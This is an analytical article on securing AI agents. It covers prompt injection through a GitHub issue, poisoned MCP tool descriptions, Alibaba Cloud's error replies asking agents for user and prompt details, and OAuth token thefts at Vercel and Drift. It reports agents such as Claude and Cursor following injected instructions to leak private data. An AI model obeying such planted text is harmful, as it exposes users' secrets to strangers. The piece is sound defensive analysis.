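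*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes the attack. The company set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal information. It connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's MCP server and used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

The attacker first filed an issue containing instructions for an agent. "Issue" is GitHub's term for a bug report or request, and any GitHub user can file one in a public repository. The account's owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues in the Pac-Man project. When Claude reached the attacker's issue, it followed the instructions by reading the private repositories and opening a pull request in the public one. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, and anyone can read it if the repository is public. This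 one revealed the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

GitHub's permissions allowed every step. The outsider was allowed to file an issue, and the owner had asked the agent to read issues. The token let the agent read the private repositories and open pull requests, just as the owner could. But the calls were not compared with one another, so no check detected that the agent was moving private text to a public page at the outsider's request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which specific actions are authorised.

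The exit channel is also harder to remove than the ones in Copilot. Microsoft could stop Copilot from loading outside images without removing anything customers had bought it for, but opening pull requests is one of the main reasons to connect an agent to GitHub.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs replies that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, and the demonstration applies to those users. It doesn't show how often the attack would work, because the company doesn't report how many times it tried it. Newer models also resist such instructions better.

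### Whether the user had simply misconfigured the agent

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, ridiculed the report in *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*. RBAC is role-based access control, the long-standing practice of giving people only the permissions their role requires. He argues that the attack works only if a user gives the agent access to everything and then disables the security prompts or approves them without reading them. GitHub has for years offered tokens limited to chosen repositories. With a token for only the Pac-Man project, Claude could not have read the private repositories, whatever instructions the issue contained.

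He is right that this would have worked, and it costs nothing. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but considers tokens too rigid for this. A developer who works on private code in the morning and public bug reports in the afternoon would need two tokens and have to remember to switch. The company instead proposes a rule that allows an agent only one repository per session. Software enforces the rule by blocking any call to a different repository from the one used earlier in the session. In the demonstration, the rule would have blocked Claude's first attempt to open a private repository.

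The rule would also block a developer from copying a fix from a private repository to a public one. It covers only repository actions, so text from a single private repository could still leave through an email tool on another server. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, which is one reason Ottenheimer objects to the label "critical vulnerability". The company itself writes that GitHub's server code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by patching it. The two sides therefore disagree less about how the leak works than about whether it is reasonable to rely on users to prevent it through configuration.

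### What GitHub and the makers of clients have changed

GitHub has nevertheless added several protections. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its remote server and blocking passwords, access keys and similar secrets by default. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to emigrate in Invariant Labs' pull request, because neither looks like an access key.

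In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, also on by default, that removes text hidden from human readers, such as invisible characters. The filter makes an attack easier for a person to notice, but an attacker can still write the instructions in visible text and rely on nobody reading the issue first. The same release let users enable individual tools, so someone who only wants a summary of issues does not have to give the agent a tool for opening pull requests.

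The release also introduced Lockdown mode, which comes closer to preventing the demonstrated attack. In public repositories, it hides from the agent any content written by people who lack permission to change the code. But users have to turn it on, and maintainers who do can no longer use the agent to read bug reports from the public. According to Aikido (2026), versions of the server up to 1.0.2 could also incorrectly determine who had permission, which could let an outsider's text past the filter. Version 1.0.3 fixed this.

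A more recent approach checks where data came from and where it is going. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how Microsoft and GitHub added optional labels to the results that GitHub's server returns. Content from a public repository is labeled "public" and "untrusted", and content from a private one "private" and "trusted". The client keeps a running label for the session, updating it to the more cautious value as results arrive. Once the agent has read a public issue and a private file, the session counts as both untrusted and private, and a fixed rule stops the agent from posting publicly on its own. This rule would have blocked the pull request regardless of what the issue said.

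The labels have no effect unless the client enforces a rule based on them. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, can enforce such a rule, but the option is experimental and covers only selected GitHub tools, not other servers. Assuming that private repositories are trustworthy is also risky, because companies copy customers' messages into internal systems.

GitHub also offers Agentic Workflows, automated agents that run inside repositories. They can ignore content from authors below a chosen level of trust, and maintainers can raise an item's trust level by endorsing it. But GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that this filter cannot yet prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks private data but does not control where it goes. A maintainer can still restrict a workflow to one repository.

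Other companies that make clients have done less about combinations. In August 2025 the security company Zenity Labs showed that a support email could make Cursor leak an access token. According to Willison, when Zenity told Cursor, the company called it a known issue and advised users to review each MCP server and connect only those that read trusted content. A year later, Anthropic made new Claude Code sessions on most plans use software to approve actions by default. This spares users constant prompts but relies on the software judging each action correctly.

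### Who should prevent dangerous combinations

Willison tells users to avoid the lethal trifecta because vendors will not protect them from it. Researchers have proposed safer designs for agents, but Willison points out that only an application's developer can build them in, so they do not help users who combine tools from different suppliers.

GitHub's server is an awkward example for his argument, because it contained the whole trifecta by itself and the user did not have to mix suppliers. GitHub could also offer Lockdown mode because it had a record of who wrote each issue. Zenity's attack on Cursor supports him better. Companies often connect Zendesk, which handles customer support, to Jira, which tracks work, so that a customer's email becomes a ticket. In the attack, the user had connected Cursor to Jira and asked it to look at such a ticket. Instructions in the ticket made Cursor search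 the user's code for an access token and send it to an outside website. Zendesk and Jira had passed on a support request as intended, and neither had a way to detect that an agent with access to private code would read it.

In a second post, flyingpenguin's *Solid TEE is the Antidote to Simon's Lethal AI Trifecta*, Ottenheimer praises Willison's analysis but objects that the industry pushes liability onto users, who have to make perfect decisions about combinations they often do not understand. He adds that security professionals get these decisions wrong too. The objection is hard to reconcile with his mockery of the GitHub user who chose too broad a token, but it is a good one. To follow Willison's advice in the Zendesk case, a user would need to know that a ticket in the company's own Jira might contain text written by a stranger.

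Ottenheimer wants systems that are hard to configure unsafely. He proposes running agents in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the operating system cannot read, and keeping personal data in stores that the user controls through Solid, an open standard. The hardware alone would not have stopped the GitHub leak, because the owner had authorised both the reading and the writing. He also requires the system to process untrusted content separately from private data. This would help, and a client can do it without special hardware.

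If users cannot judge combinations of tools and suppliers cannot see them, the maker of the client can best set safe defaults. The client has the full list of connected tools and passes every result to the model, so it can refuse a call based on what the agent has read, whichever server the text came from. An employer's security team can also restrict which servers staff connect, but people using an agent at home have no such team. MCP makes such controls easier because calls pass through a known interface. Willison notes that a full coding agent with unrestricted internet access hardly needs MCP, but that MCP helps developers limit which services an agent can reach and record what it does.

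Clients can already get some of the information they need from four optional hints that a server can attach to a tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The hints indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended outside world. A tool without hints is assumed to be able to make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. Microsoft suggests that clients could always allow tools that only read within a closed system, and ask the user to review destructive ones. But a malicious server can supply false hints, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they do not trust.

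### Three rules applied to the same five tools

A client that restricts combinations of actions needs a rule for which ones to refuse. Willison's rule is to withhold access to at least one of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Kellogg (2025), in *MCP Colors*, reduces these to two labels. Red marks tools and inputs that bring in untrusted content, and blue marks critical actions, such as deleting an email or writing to the chief executive. An agent may have red or blue but not both. He leaves out private data because his own agents always handle it. His method also saves work because people can label tools one at a time instead of checking every combination. GitHub's 93 tools alone form 129,766 groups of three, far more than anyone would test.

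Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes state or communicates externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. A new session starts with an empty prompt, which removes anything an attacker placed in the old one.

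Suppose a developer connects the five tools below. A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. The email tool can send messages only to the chief executive of the developer's company.

| Tool | Part of the trifecta | Kellogg's label | Meta's property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues in a public repository | Untrusted content | Red | A |
| Read private repositories | Private data | None | B |
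| Open a pull request in the public repository | External communication | Blue | C |
| Delete a branch in the public repository | None | Blue | C |
| Email the chief executive | None | Blue | None, because the recipient is trusted |

Five tools allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. The trifecta rule forbids the four that contain all of the first three tools. Meta's rule requires supervision for six, and Kellogg's forbids fourteen. Each stricter rule also covers every combination that the looser ones cover. The cases below show where the rules differ.

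| Combination | Trifecta | Red and blue | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issues, private repositories, pull request | Refuse | Refuse | Supervise |
| Public issues, private repositories, branch deletion | Allow | Refuse | Supervise |
| Public issues, private repositories, email to chief executive | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Public issues, pull request | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Private repositories, pull request | Allow | Allow | Allow |

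All three rules catch Invariant Labs' attack. The trifecta rule covers only theft, so it allows the combination with branch deletion, even though a stranger's issue could make the agent destroy work. The email could not carry data to an attacker, but it could embarrass the developer, which is why Kellogg treats such messages as critical.

The fourth combination matters most in practice, because many maintainers want an agent to read a public bug report and propose a fix. Kellogg's rule forbids this unless someone first removes the red label from the report, for instance by having a person review it. Meta's rule allows it, and its diagram marks as safe the combination of untrustworthy input and changes of state. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that this combination can do harm even without private data. A stranger could, for example, steer the agent into proposing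 malicious code. The risk seems acceptable here because a maintainer can still reject a pull request, but it would be less acceptable with a tool that changed the code directly.

None of the rules prohibits the last combination, although the agent could publish private code by mistake, even with no attacker involved. Meta says that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

Meta's rule seems the best of the three for a client's default settings. It covers destruction as well as theft, and still allows an agent to handle public bug reports. Kellogg's is better for a company whose agents always hold private data, because Meta's rule would then require supervision for most of the work he forbids.

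All three are hard to apply to whole tools, because the same tool can belong in different rows. GitHub's tool for fetching a file can read a public or a private repository, depending on the name the model supplies. Anyone who labels the tool in advance has to assume the worst, which also blocks safe uses. Labelling each result, as Microsoft and GitHub do, avoids this. It also lets a client leave every tool connected and block the pull request only once the agent has read both a stranger's issue and a private file.

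### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The rules above deal with dangerous content that honest tools fetch, but the tools themselves can also be dishonest. The client puts each tool's description, written by the server's author, into the prompt. An attacker who runs or takes over a server can therefore hide instructions in the description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of it in 5.5 per cent.

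In one test, Huang and colleagues gave the model a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions to first read files containing credentials and pass their contents along as an extra input. A user who asks for a sum gets the right answer, and the server also receives the credentials. Some clients show the extra input in the approval prompt, but the user has to scroll sideways to see all of it.

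The team tried four such attacks on seven clients in November 2025. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, 7 partly successful for the attacker and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor. The fifth came from the coding assistant Cline, which refused to hand over the files but let a tool download and run a remote script. Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions for suspicious content.

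The paper concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but its tests do not separate the two well. Claude Desktop passed the file test because its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read the files, whereas Cursor ran several models on its default setting. The Claude Code result gives the conclusion some support, since Claude Code used the same model as Claude Desktop and did slightly worse on that test. The clients and models are also a year old, so the results are a poor guide to which product is safest now.

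Huang and colleagues also built a threat model of MCP with 57 threats, and scored each from 0 to 50 by adding ratings for damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and ease of discovery. Tool poisoning scored 46.5, which they classed as critical. Theft of data across repositories, the kind of leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, scored only 18.5. They rated it "difficult or impossible" to reproduce and thought it required advanced technical skills. This assessment is hard to accept because Invariant Labs' attacker needed only a GitHub account and a persuasive issue. The scores are their own judgements, partly based on an existing ranking of MCP vulnerabilities, and are not a good reason for a security team to delay addressing the GitHub leak.

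Poisoned descriptions can also get past the rules for combining tools. An agent that can read private repositories and open public pull requests, but not read issues, passes all three rules. If the developer then adds a poisoned calculator, its description puts an attacker's instructions into the prompt before the agent has fetched anything. Someone who labelled the calculator by its function would give it no colour and none of Meta's properties, so the agent would still pass. A client that applies any of these rules therefore has to treat every tool description from an untrusted server as untrusted content, even if the agent never calls the tool.

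Checking a server before installing it helps only if the server stays the same. Huang and colleagues use the term "rug pull" for an attack in which an operator changes a server for the worse after it has gained users' trust. They recommend that clients scan tool descriptions at registration, show them to users in full, and refuse later changes unless the server registers the tool again.

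## Alibaba Cloud's error messages: a known supplier sends instructions to agents

A tool's replies go into the model's prompt, as its description does. A supplier that runs the service behind the tool can change those replies at any time without changing the software on the user's computer. In December 2026 a developer reported that the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud had answered his agent's queries with instructions to hand over information about him and his work.

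### An error message written for an agent

Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool lets customers manage their rented servers, databases and storage by typing commands. The company says the tool covers more than 300 services, and that AI agents can write the commands and read the results directly.

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had let an agent use the tool for about an hour to look up ordinary account information. On the night of 30 November, calls to several services began to fail. Some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text was written as if it came from an "analysis proxy" that required the client to identify itself, and it listed what the agent should send.

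| Information requested | Where an agent would find it |
|---|---|
| The user's login name and the email address on their code changes | Settings on the computer |
| Public IP address and, on a rented machine, its provider, region and identifier | The network and the cloud provider's own information service |
| The agent's name and model | Environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) and configuration files |
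| Address of the project's code repository | The project's folder |
| The agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools | The prompt |

The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this. According to *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text also contained a threat to reject the agent's requests and a promise to unlock them if it complied. An agent trying to finish a task has an obvious reason to comply. The developer sent nothing and never contacted the return address.

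### What a valid certificate proves

At first the developer could not tell who had written the text. Someone might have tampered with his copy of the tool, or a program between his computer and Alibaba might have rewritten the reply. He therefore repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the computer already trusts, that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain. A server that proves it holds the key must be acting for the domain's owner, and nobody between the server and the computer can alter its replies unnoticed.

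The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his Mac held no extra certificate that would have let an intermediary pose as the company. He also got the same reply from a different client, but only when the request carried the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. Small changes to the string produced ordinary errors. These checks were fairly convincing evidence against a tampered tool, although they came from one person's computer and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the replies on 2 December, which removed most of the doubt.

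The certificate let the developer confirm that the reply came from Alibaba Cloud's systems, but not that its instructions could be trusted. The certificate would have been equally valid if an intruder had taken over the server, or if the reply had included a file name chosen by a stranger. Here the company itself had written the text, and following it would still have been against the user's interests.

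Anyone whose threat model counts a supplier under contract as a trusted source would wrongly conclude that an agent with access to private files and Alibaba's tool read no untrusted content, and the agent would pass Willison's trifecta test. Cornelißen notes that the return address was on the same Alibaba domain, so a rule allowing the agent to contact only its cloud provider would have let the data through.

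Cornelißen concludes that an agent should treat whatever a tool returns as content, never as an instruction, unless the user has expressly asked it to carry out instructions from that source. That is a good default, but an agent that ignored every suggestion in an error message would be much less useful. If a query fails because it lacks a region, for example, the agent should read the message and add one. Alibaba Cloud encourages this. According to *AI Mode*, a page of the tool's manual, versions from 3.5.0 detect common agents automatically and give them structured errors that include the cause and the next step. The developer had an earlier version, 3.3.4.

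The rule of thumb that David C passes on works better here. Under it, a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A customer has already agreed to let Alibaba Cloud see queries about their Alibaba account, so the agent can safely correct such a query on the company's advice. The customer has not agreed to let the company browse their laptop, so an error message should not be able to make the agent open local files or send the company anything beyond a corrected query.

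Labelling the reply as untrusted would not be enough to enforce this. Cornelißen describes a security-testing framework, ARTEX, that marked tool output as untrusted, but the model still carried out an injected command. The restriction has to be in the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls.

### Alibaba Cloud's explanation

In its statement on the Chinese social network Weibo, Alibaba Cloud described the text as a defence against abuse. It said a user's frequent calls through an agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. According to the company, this helped it tell suspicious automation from normal use, and it would use the details only for security. It said that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and would no longer send countermeasures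 as prompts.

The motive is plausible. In October, *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported more than 2,600 attempts by AI agents against Alibaba's map service, though nothing connects them to this episode. A request like this might catch a careless abuser whose agent reports its own task. But a careful one would tell the agent to refuse or lie, so the method would collect information mainly from people who had taken no precautions, including ordinary customers. The company could instead have shown the user an error asking them to contact support, leaving the decision to a person.

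The company was also already aware of the danger. Alibaba Cloud's *Qoder integration guide*, for users of its own coding agent, warns that coding agents face prompt injection and may expose source code and access keys. *正面硬刚Anthropic？* (张, 2026) reports that in July Alibaba had told its staff to stop using Claude Code after developers found that the tool covertly marked users in China.

The company's account of the trigger does not quite fit the developer's tests. The company blamed a high rate of calls, but he received the text after a single request carrying the tool's identifying string, even without an access key. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to his setup. If so, the trace was probably attached to something like his IP address, because a request without a key does not identify an account. That would also explain why the other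 forum user saw nothing unusual, but nobody has confirmed it.

James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published nearly the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's queries began to fail. According to Cornelißen, Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a target in a private bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. No one has established a link between the two cases, but if they share an origin, the practice may extend beyond one supplier's command-line tool.

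There is no evidence that any agent sent the requested data. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any, and it has not confirmed that the change is complete. Cornelißen advises people who use coding agents with cloud tools to search their logs from late November for the distinctive terms in the message, and to check what the agent read and sent afterwards.

### Why a coding agent has so much to give away

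A coding agent usually runs on the developer's computer under the developer's account, so it can open the same files and start the same programs as the developer. When the agent queries the cloud, the command-line tool authenticates with a key from the developer's settings, and the server's reply goes into the prompt. An error from Alibaba's server therefore reaches a model that can, in its next step, read the developer's configuration and start an upload.

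Outsiders can exploit the same position. Khan's *Clinejection* examined an automated agent that sorted bug reports for the coding assistant Cline. In his tests, a report whose title looked like a tool error could get the agent to install software chosen by the attacker. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* described a flaw in Amazon's coding agent that let malicious files in a project trigger data theft once the user opened the project and sent the agent a message.

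The developer in the Alibaba episode was an end user, because he had written neither the command-line tool nor the service behind it and could not change what the service returned. He could control where the agent ran, what it could reach and which actions he approved. In August, Willison (2026) shared advice to run unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or another sandbox, to restrict their network traffic, and to keep home directories, login keys and cloud credentials away from them.

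In a sandbox, some of Alibaba's requests would have revealed little of use. The login name inside a container is often generic, and an agent without access to the home directory cannot read the user's personal settings. Alibaba would normally have seen the IP address anyway, since a server sees the address a request comes from. But the model needs the agent's task and instructions in its prompt, so only a control on outgoing requests could have kept them from Alibaba. Developers also cannot simply withhold cloud credentials from an agent that must query their cloud account.

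### Keeping keys out of the prompt

An access key works for whoever holds it, as does an OAuth token stolen from a supplier. Many keys are already exposed. *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Keys Exposed on Gitee* (Jungco, 2026) describes a scan of public projects on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, that found 26,400 working keys, including some for Alibaba Cloud.

Agents create new ways for API keys to leak. If a user pastes a key into a chat, the application may copy it into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory and any code the model writes. An injected instruction can later make the agent retrieve it from any of these. Telling the model to keep the key secret does not protect it, because the attack works by changing what the model does. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the key should never reach the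 model, and describes a vault that makes authenticated calls on the agent's behalf.

The vault stores each key in a record called a connector, along with the address of the service the key is for. Code written by the agent runs in a sandbox and receives only the connector's name. The code prepares a request without the key, and a trusted component outside its reach adds the key if the request is going to the connector's declared address. The agent receives the service's answer without ever holding the key.

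On 27 September 2026 the team tested this from inside the sandbox, with one connector for GitHub and another for FRED, a source of US economic data. They ran 16 checks and decided the expected result of each in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no key, which showed that the vault was supplying one and the network worked. Without that check, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed many of the others.

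The remaining checks tested for leaked credentials. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables resembled a key, and none of 12 usual locations for credential files existed. Three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no key. OpenAI's interface rejected a request as unauthenticated while the GitHub connector was attached, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there. Two cloud services that can issue temporary credentials to programs were unreachable.

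All 16 checks gave the expected security result, but one of the two connectors did not work. The vault was set to put FRED's key in a header, but FRED requires it in the address, so the request failed without exposing anything. Storing keys centrally does not ensure that they are configured correctly. It also puts many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets it stored for users.

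The team works for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and tested it in the company's own account. Its sixteen checks can show that the design works, but not how well it withstands a determined attacker. The team did not examine how the vault encrypts or stores keys, test redirected requests, or run prompt injection attacks. It estimated the vault's benefit by multiplying its own judgements of likelihood and impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The risk score for pasting a secret into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection falls from 25 to 12. The score for an agent with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because the agent can still delete a database through the vault if the key allows it.

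A developer can reduce that last risk by giving the agent a separate, short-lived credential with narrow permissions. The queries in the Alibaba episode needed only read permission.

The vault would have done little about Alibaba's request, which did not ask for a password or key. It could have limited the side effects, because the agent was supposed to search environment variables and configuration files, where developers often keep keys. But the data would have gone to Alibaba's own domain, and a connector that covered the whole domain would have accepted that destination and might have attached the developer's credentials to the upload. Kenney and colleagues did not test a configured destination that turns hostile, but they do recommend adding a fixed rule outside the model that checks the method and path of each request as well as its host. Such a rule could have allowed the few queries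 the developer needed and refused an upload to an unfamiliar path on the same domain.

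## Vercel and Context.ai: one employee's permission opens a company's accounts

Alibaba Cloud wrote the text its customer's agent received, but a supplier can also expose its users unintentionally, when someone steals the access they have given it. In spring 2026 an intruder took OAuth tokens from Context.ai, a company that makes AI agents. One token belonged to an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. The intruder used it to reach secrets that customers had stored with Vercel.

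### What an OAuth grant gives away

Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to build a presentation from files in their Google account. The tool sends them to Google, where they sign in and see the permissions the tool is requesting. Each permission corresponds to a scope, which Google describes as a way to limit access to a user's account. One scope might cover reading files and another sending email. If the employee agrees, they have made an OAuth grant.

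Google then issues an access token and a refresh token, which the tool stores on its own servers (Agarwal, 2026, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*). The tool sends the access token with each request. When that token expires, the tool uses the refresh token to get a new one, so it can keep working for months without asking the employee again.

Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that the holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. Google issued the tokens after the employee entered their password and any second login code, so a thief needs neither. A refresh token usually works only with the tool's own credentials, but an intruder on the tool's servers may find those too. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), tokens survive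 a password change and companies rarely review them after the first authorisation. The scopes still apply, so a thief cannot send mail with a token that only allows reading files.

### From a game cheat to customers' secrets

Hudson Rock, an outside security company, reported the earliest known step. According to its *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), malware called Lumma Stealer infected the computer of a Context.ai employee in February, after the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The malware collected logins for several developer tools and for Google Workspace, Google's email and office software for organisations.

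Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that this infection let the attacker into Context.ai, mainly because its database contains no other infection at the company. The inference is reasonable, but no such database is complete, and Context.ai's own account, which Trend Micro cites as confirmation, does not mention malware. Hudson Rock, which sells monitoring for this kind of infection, writes that it had the stolen credentials for over a month and that revoking them at once would have prevented the whole attack. It does not say whether it warned Context.ai.

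Context.ai's *Security Update* (19 April 2026) says that the company found and stopped an intrusion into its systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the affected systems. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens from users of its AI Office Suite. In this consumer product, launched in June 2025, AI agents built documents and presentations and could act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

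According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive". Developers often keep database passwords and access keys in environment variables. Vercel encrypted all of these variables in storage, but people and systems with enough access could decrypt those not marked "sensitive". The Hacker News (2026) reported that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive variables.

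A token gives access only to what its scopes cover, so a grant for Google Workspace does not give access to Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro notes that Vercel has not disclosed how the attacker got from Google Workspace into those systems, and suggests the attacker may have used a shared login, credentials found in the employee's mail or files, or another connected tool. Hudson Rock points out that the Context.ai employee whose computer was infected also belonged to the team Context.ai had on Vercel as a customer. But that membership would not obviously have given access to other customers' projects, and both companies describe a route through the Vercel employee's account.

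Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. According to Trend Micro, OpenAI had warned a Vercel customer nine days earlier that one of the customer's keys had leaked, and the customer said the key had existed only in Vercel. This is a single report, and it does not show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. Vercel found a small number of further compromised accounts within days and closed the incident on 16 October. Vercel does not say in its bulletin how many customers lost data, but it does say that the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

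Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered to sell the stolen data for $2 million. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes Austin Larsen, a threat analyst at Google, who thought that the seller was probably an imposter but that the danger to customers was real.

### No prompt injection needed

The attacker took tokens from Context.ai and used them to reach Google without going through an agent. Neither company's account involves deceiving a language model. Neither a model that resisted every injected instruction nor a client that refused dangerous combinations of tools would have made a difference. "None of this required a novel AI attack technique," Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of the security company Nudge Security, said in comments published by The Hacker News.

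The product was an attack surface because of the access it held. An agent that acts across several applications needs permissions in each of them, while software that only formats slides has little reason to read a user's mail. Blasco says such platforms collect many broad grants and often belong to young companies without mature security programmes. The mail assistant described at the start has the same weakness. If its developer stores all users' tokens on one server, an intruder there may be able to read every connected mailbox without sending anyone a malicious email.

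Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had also sped up the attack, because the intruders moved so fast and knew Vercel so well. But ordinary scripts can list variables quickly too, and Vercel has not published evidence showing whether AI was involved.

### What each party could have changed

In its statement, Context.ai emphasizes that Vercel was not a customer, that the employee had chosen "Allow All", and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. These points may all be true, but Context.ai chose which permissions its product requested, and Agarwal says the employee granted all of them. Context.ai also decided how to store the tokens.

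Context.ai had another chance to limit the damage in March, when it learned that an intruder had been in its systems. It could have assumed that every token there was stolen and had them all cancelled. Context.ai says the theft happened before it shut the systems down, but doesn't say whether it cancelled the tokens then. Shutting down a server does not disable tokens that someone has already copied. Whether cancelling them would have protected Vercel depends on when the attacker first used the employee's token. Trend Micro puts this in March, but neither Context.ai's nor Vercel's bulletin gives a date.

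Vercel correctly says that the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai", which it could not have prevented. But Vercel ran the Google Workspace in which its employee granted the "Allow All" permission, and its bulletin mentions neither that permission nor the settings that allowed it. *Game Over For Trust*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, says that a default-deny policy would have stopped the employee from granting those privileges.

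Vercel had also designed the storage that the attacker read. Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* shows that customers could already mark variables as sensitive before the breach, but they had to do this for each variable. Those who had not done so had no dealings with Context.ai and no reason to expect its security to affect theirs. They could have protected themselves by using the setting, but Vercel could have protected them all by making it the default.

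The employee could have refused the permissions, or perhaps granted fewer if the product offered that choice. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that it was unclear whether Vercel had approved the tool. Even a careful employee could not have inspected Context.ai's servers or noticed the stolen token. Forrester observes that clicking "allow all" is a security decision, but to employees it feels like an obvious way to be more productive.

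A second analysis, Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, blames a "definition gap". Companies check the security of suppliers they pay, so a free tool that an employee connects in a minute escapes review even if it can read the company's files. Forrester wants companies to define third parties by their access, whether or not a contract exists.

This explains what went wrong better than either company's account does, because it shows why nobody examined a grant that any security reviewer would have questioned. However, Forrester gives no source for its claim that the tool was missing from Vercel's inventories. Its statement that the attackers bypassed no controls also goes too far, since the employee had authorised the tool to access a Google account, not customers' secrets. A wider definition would not have stopped the grant unless Vercel had also required approval or checked for new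 grants quickly.

Vercel had the most opportunities to contain the damage. It could have blocked the grant, separated the employee's Google account more strictly from its internal systems, or made customers' secrets unreadable. Context.ai was best placed to prevent the theft of the token.

### Drift: a similar theft from suppliers under contract

A breach from the previous year shows how much a review of suppliers can help. Drift, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, is a chat product for company websites. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent* describes it as an AI chat agent for sales. Drift was a business product that companies had deliberately connected to their customer records in Salesforce, so Forrester's definition gap does not explain this theft well.

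According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on AWS and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers".

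This attack did not use prompt injection either. As at Vercel, the attacker wanted credentials, because one stolen record containing a key can give access to another system.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection on 20 August, and Google says the attacks then stopped. The attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this only on 28 August and then revoked those tokens. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

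The email theft also shows how a narrow grant limits damage. The attacker could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same organisation.

### What a security team can do about connected AI products

The two thefts call for overlapping measures, but the same measure does not always help in both.

| Measure | Vercel, 2026 | Drift's customers, 2025 |
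|---|---|---|
| Administrator approval of new grants | Could have blocked the employee's grant | Little help once a company had approved Drift |
| Inventory of connected products | Could have prompted a review of the grant | Showed a company which connections to check |
| Narrow scopes | Would have exposed less of the employee's account | Would have exposed fewer records |
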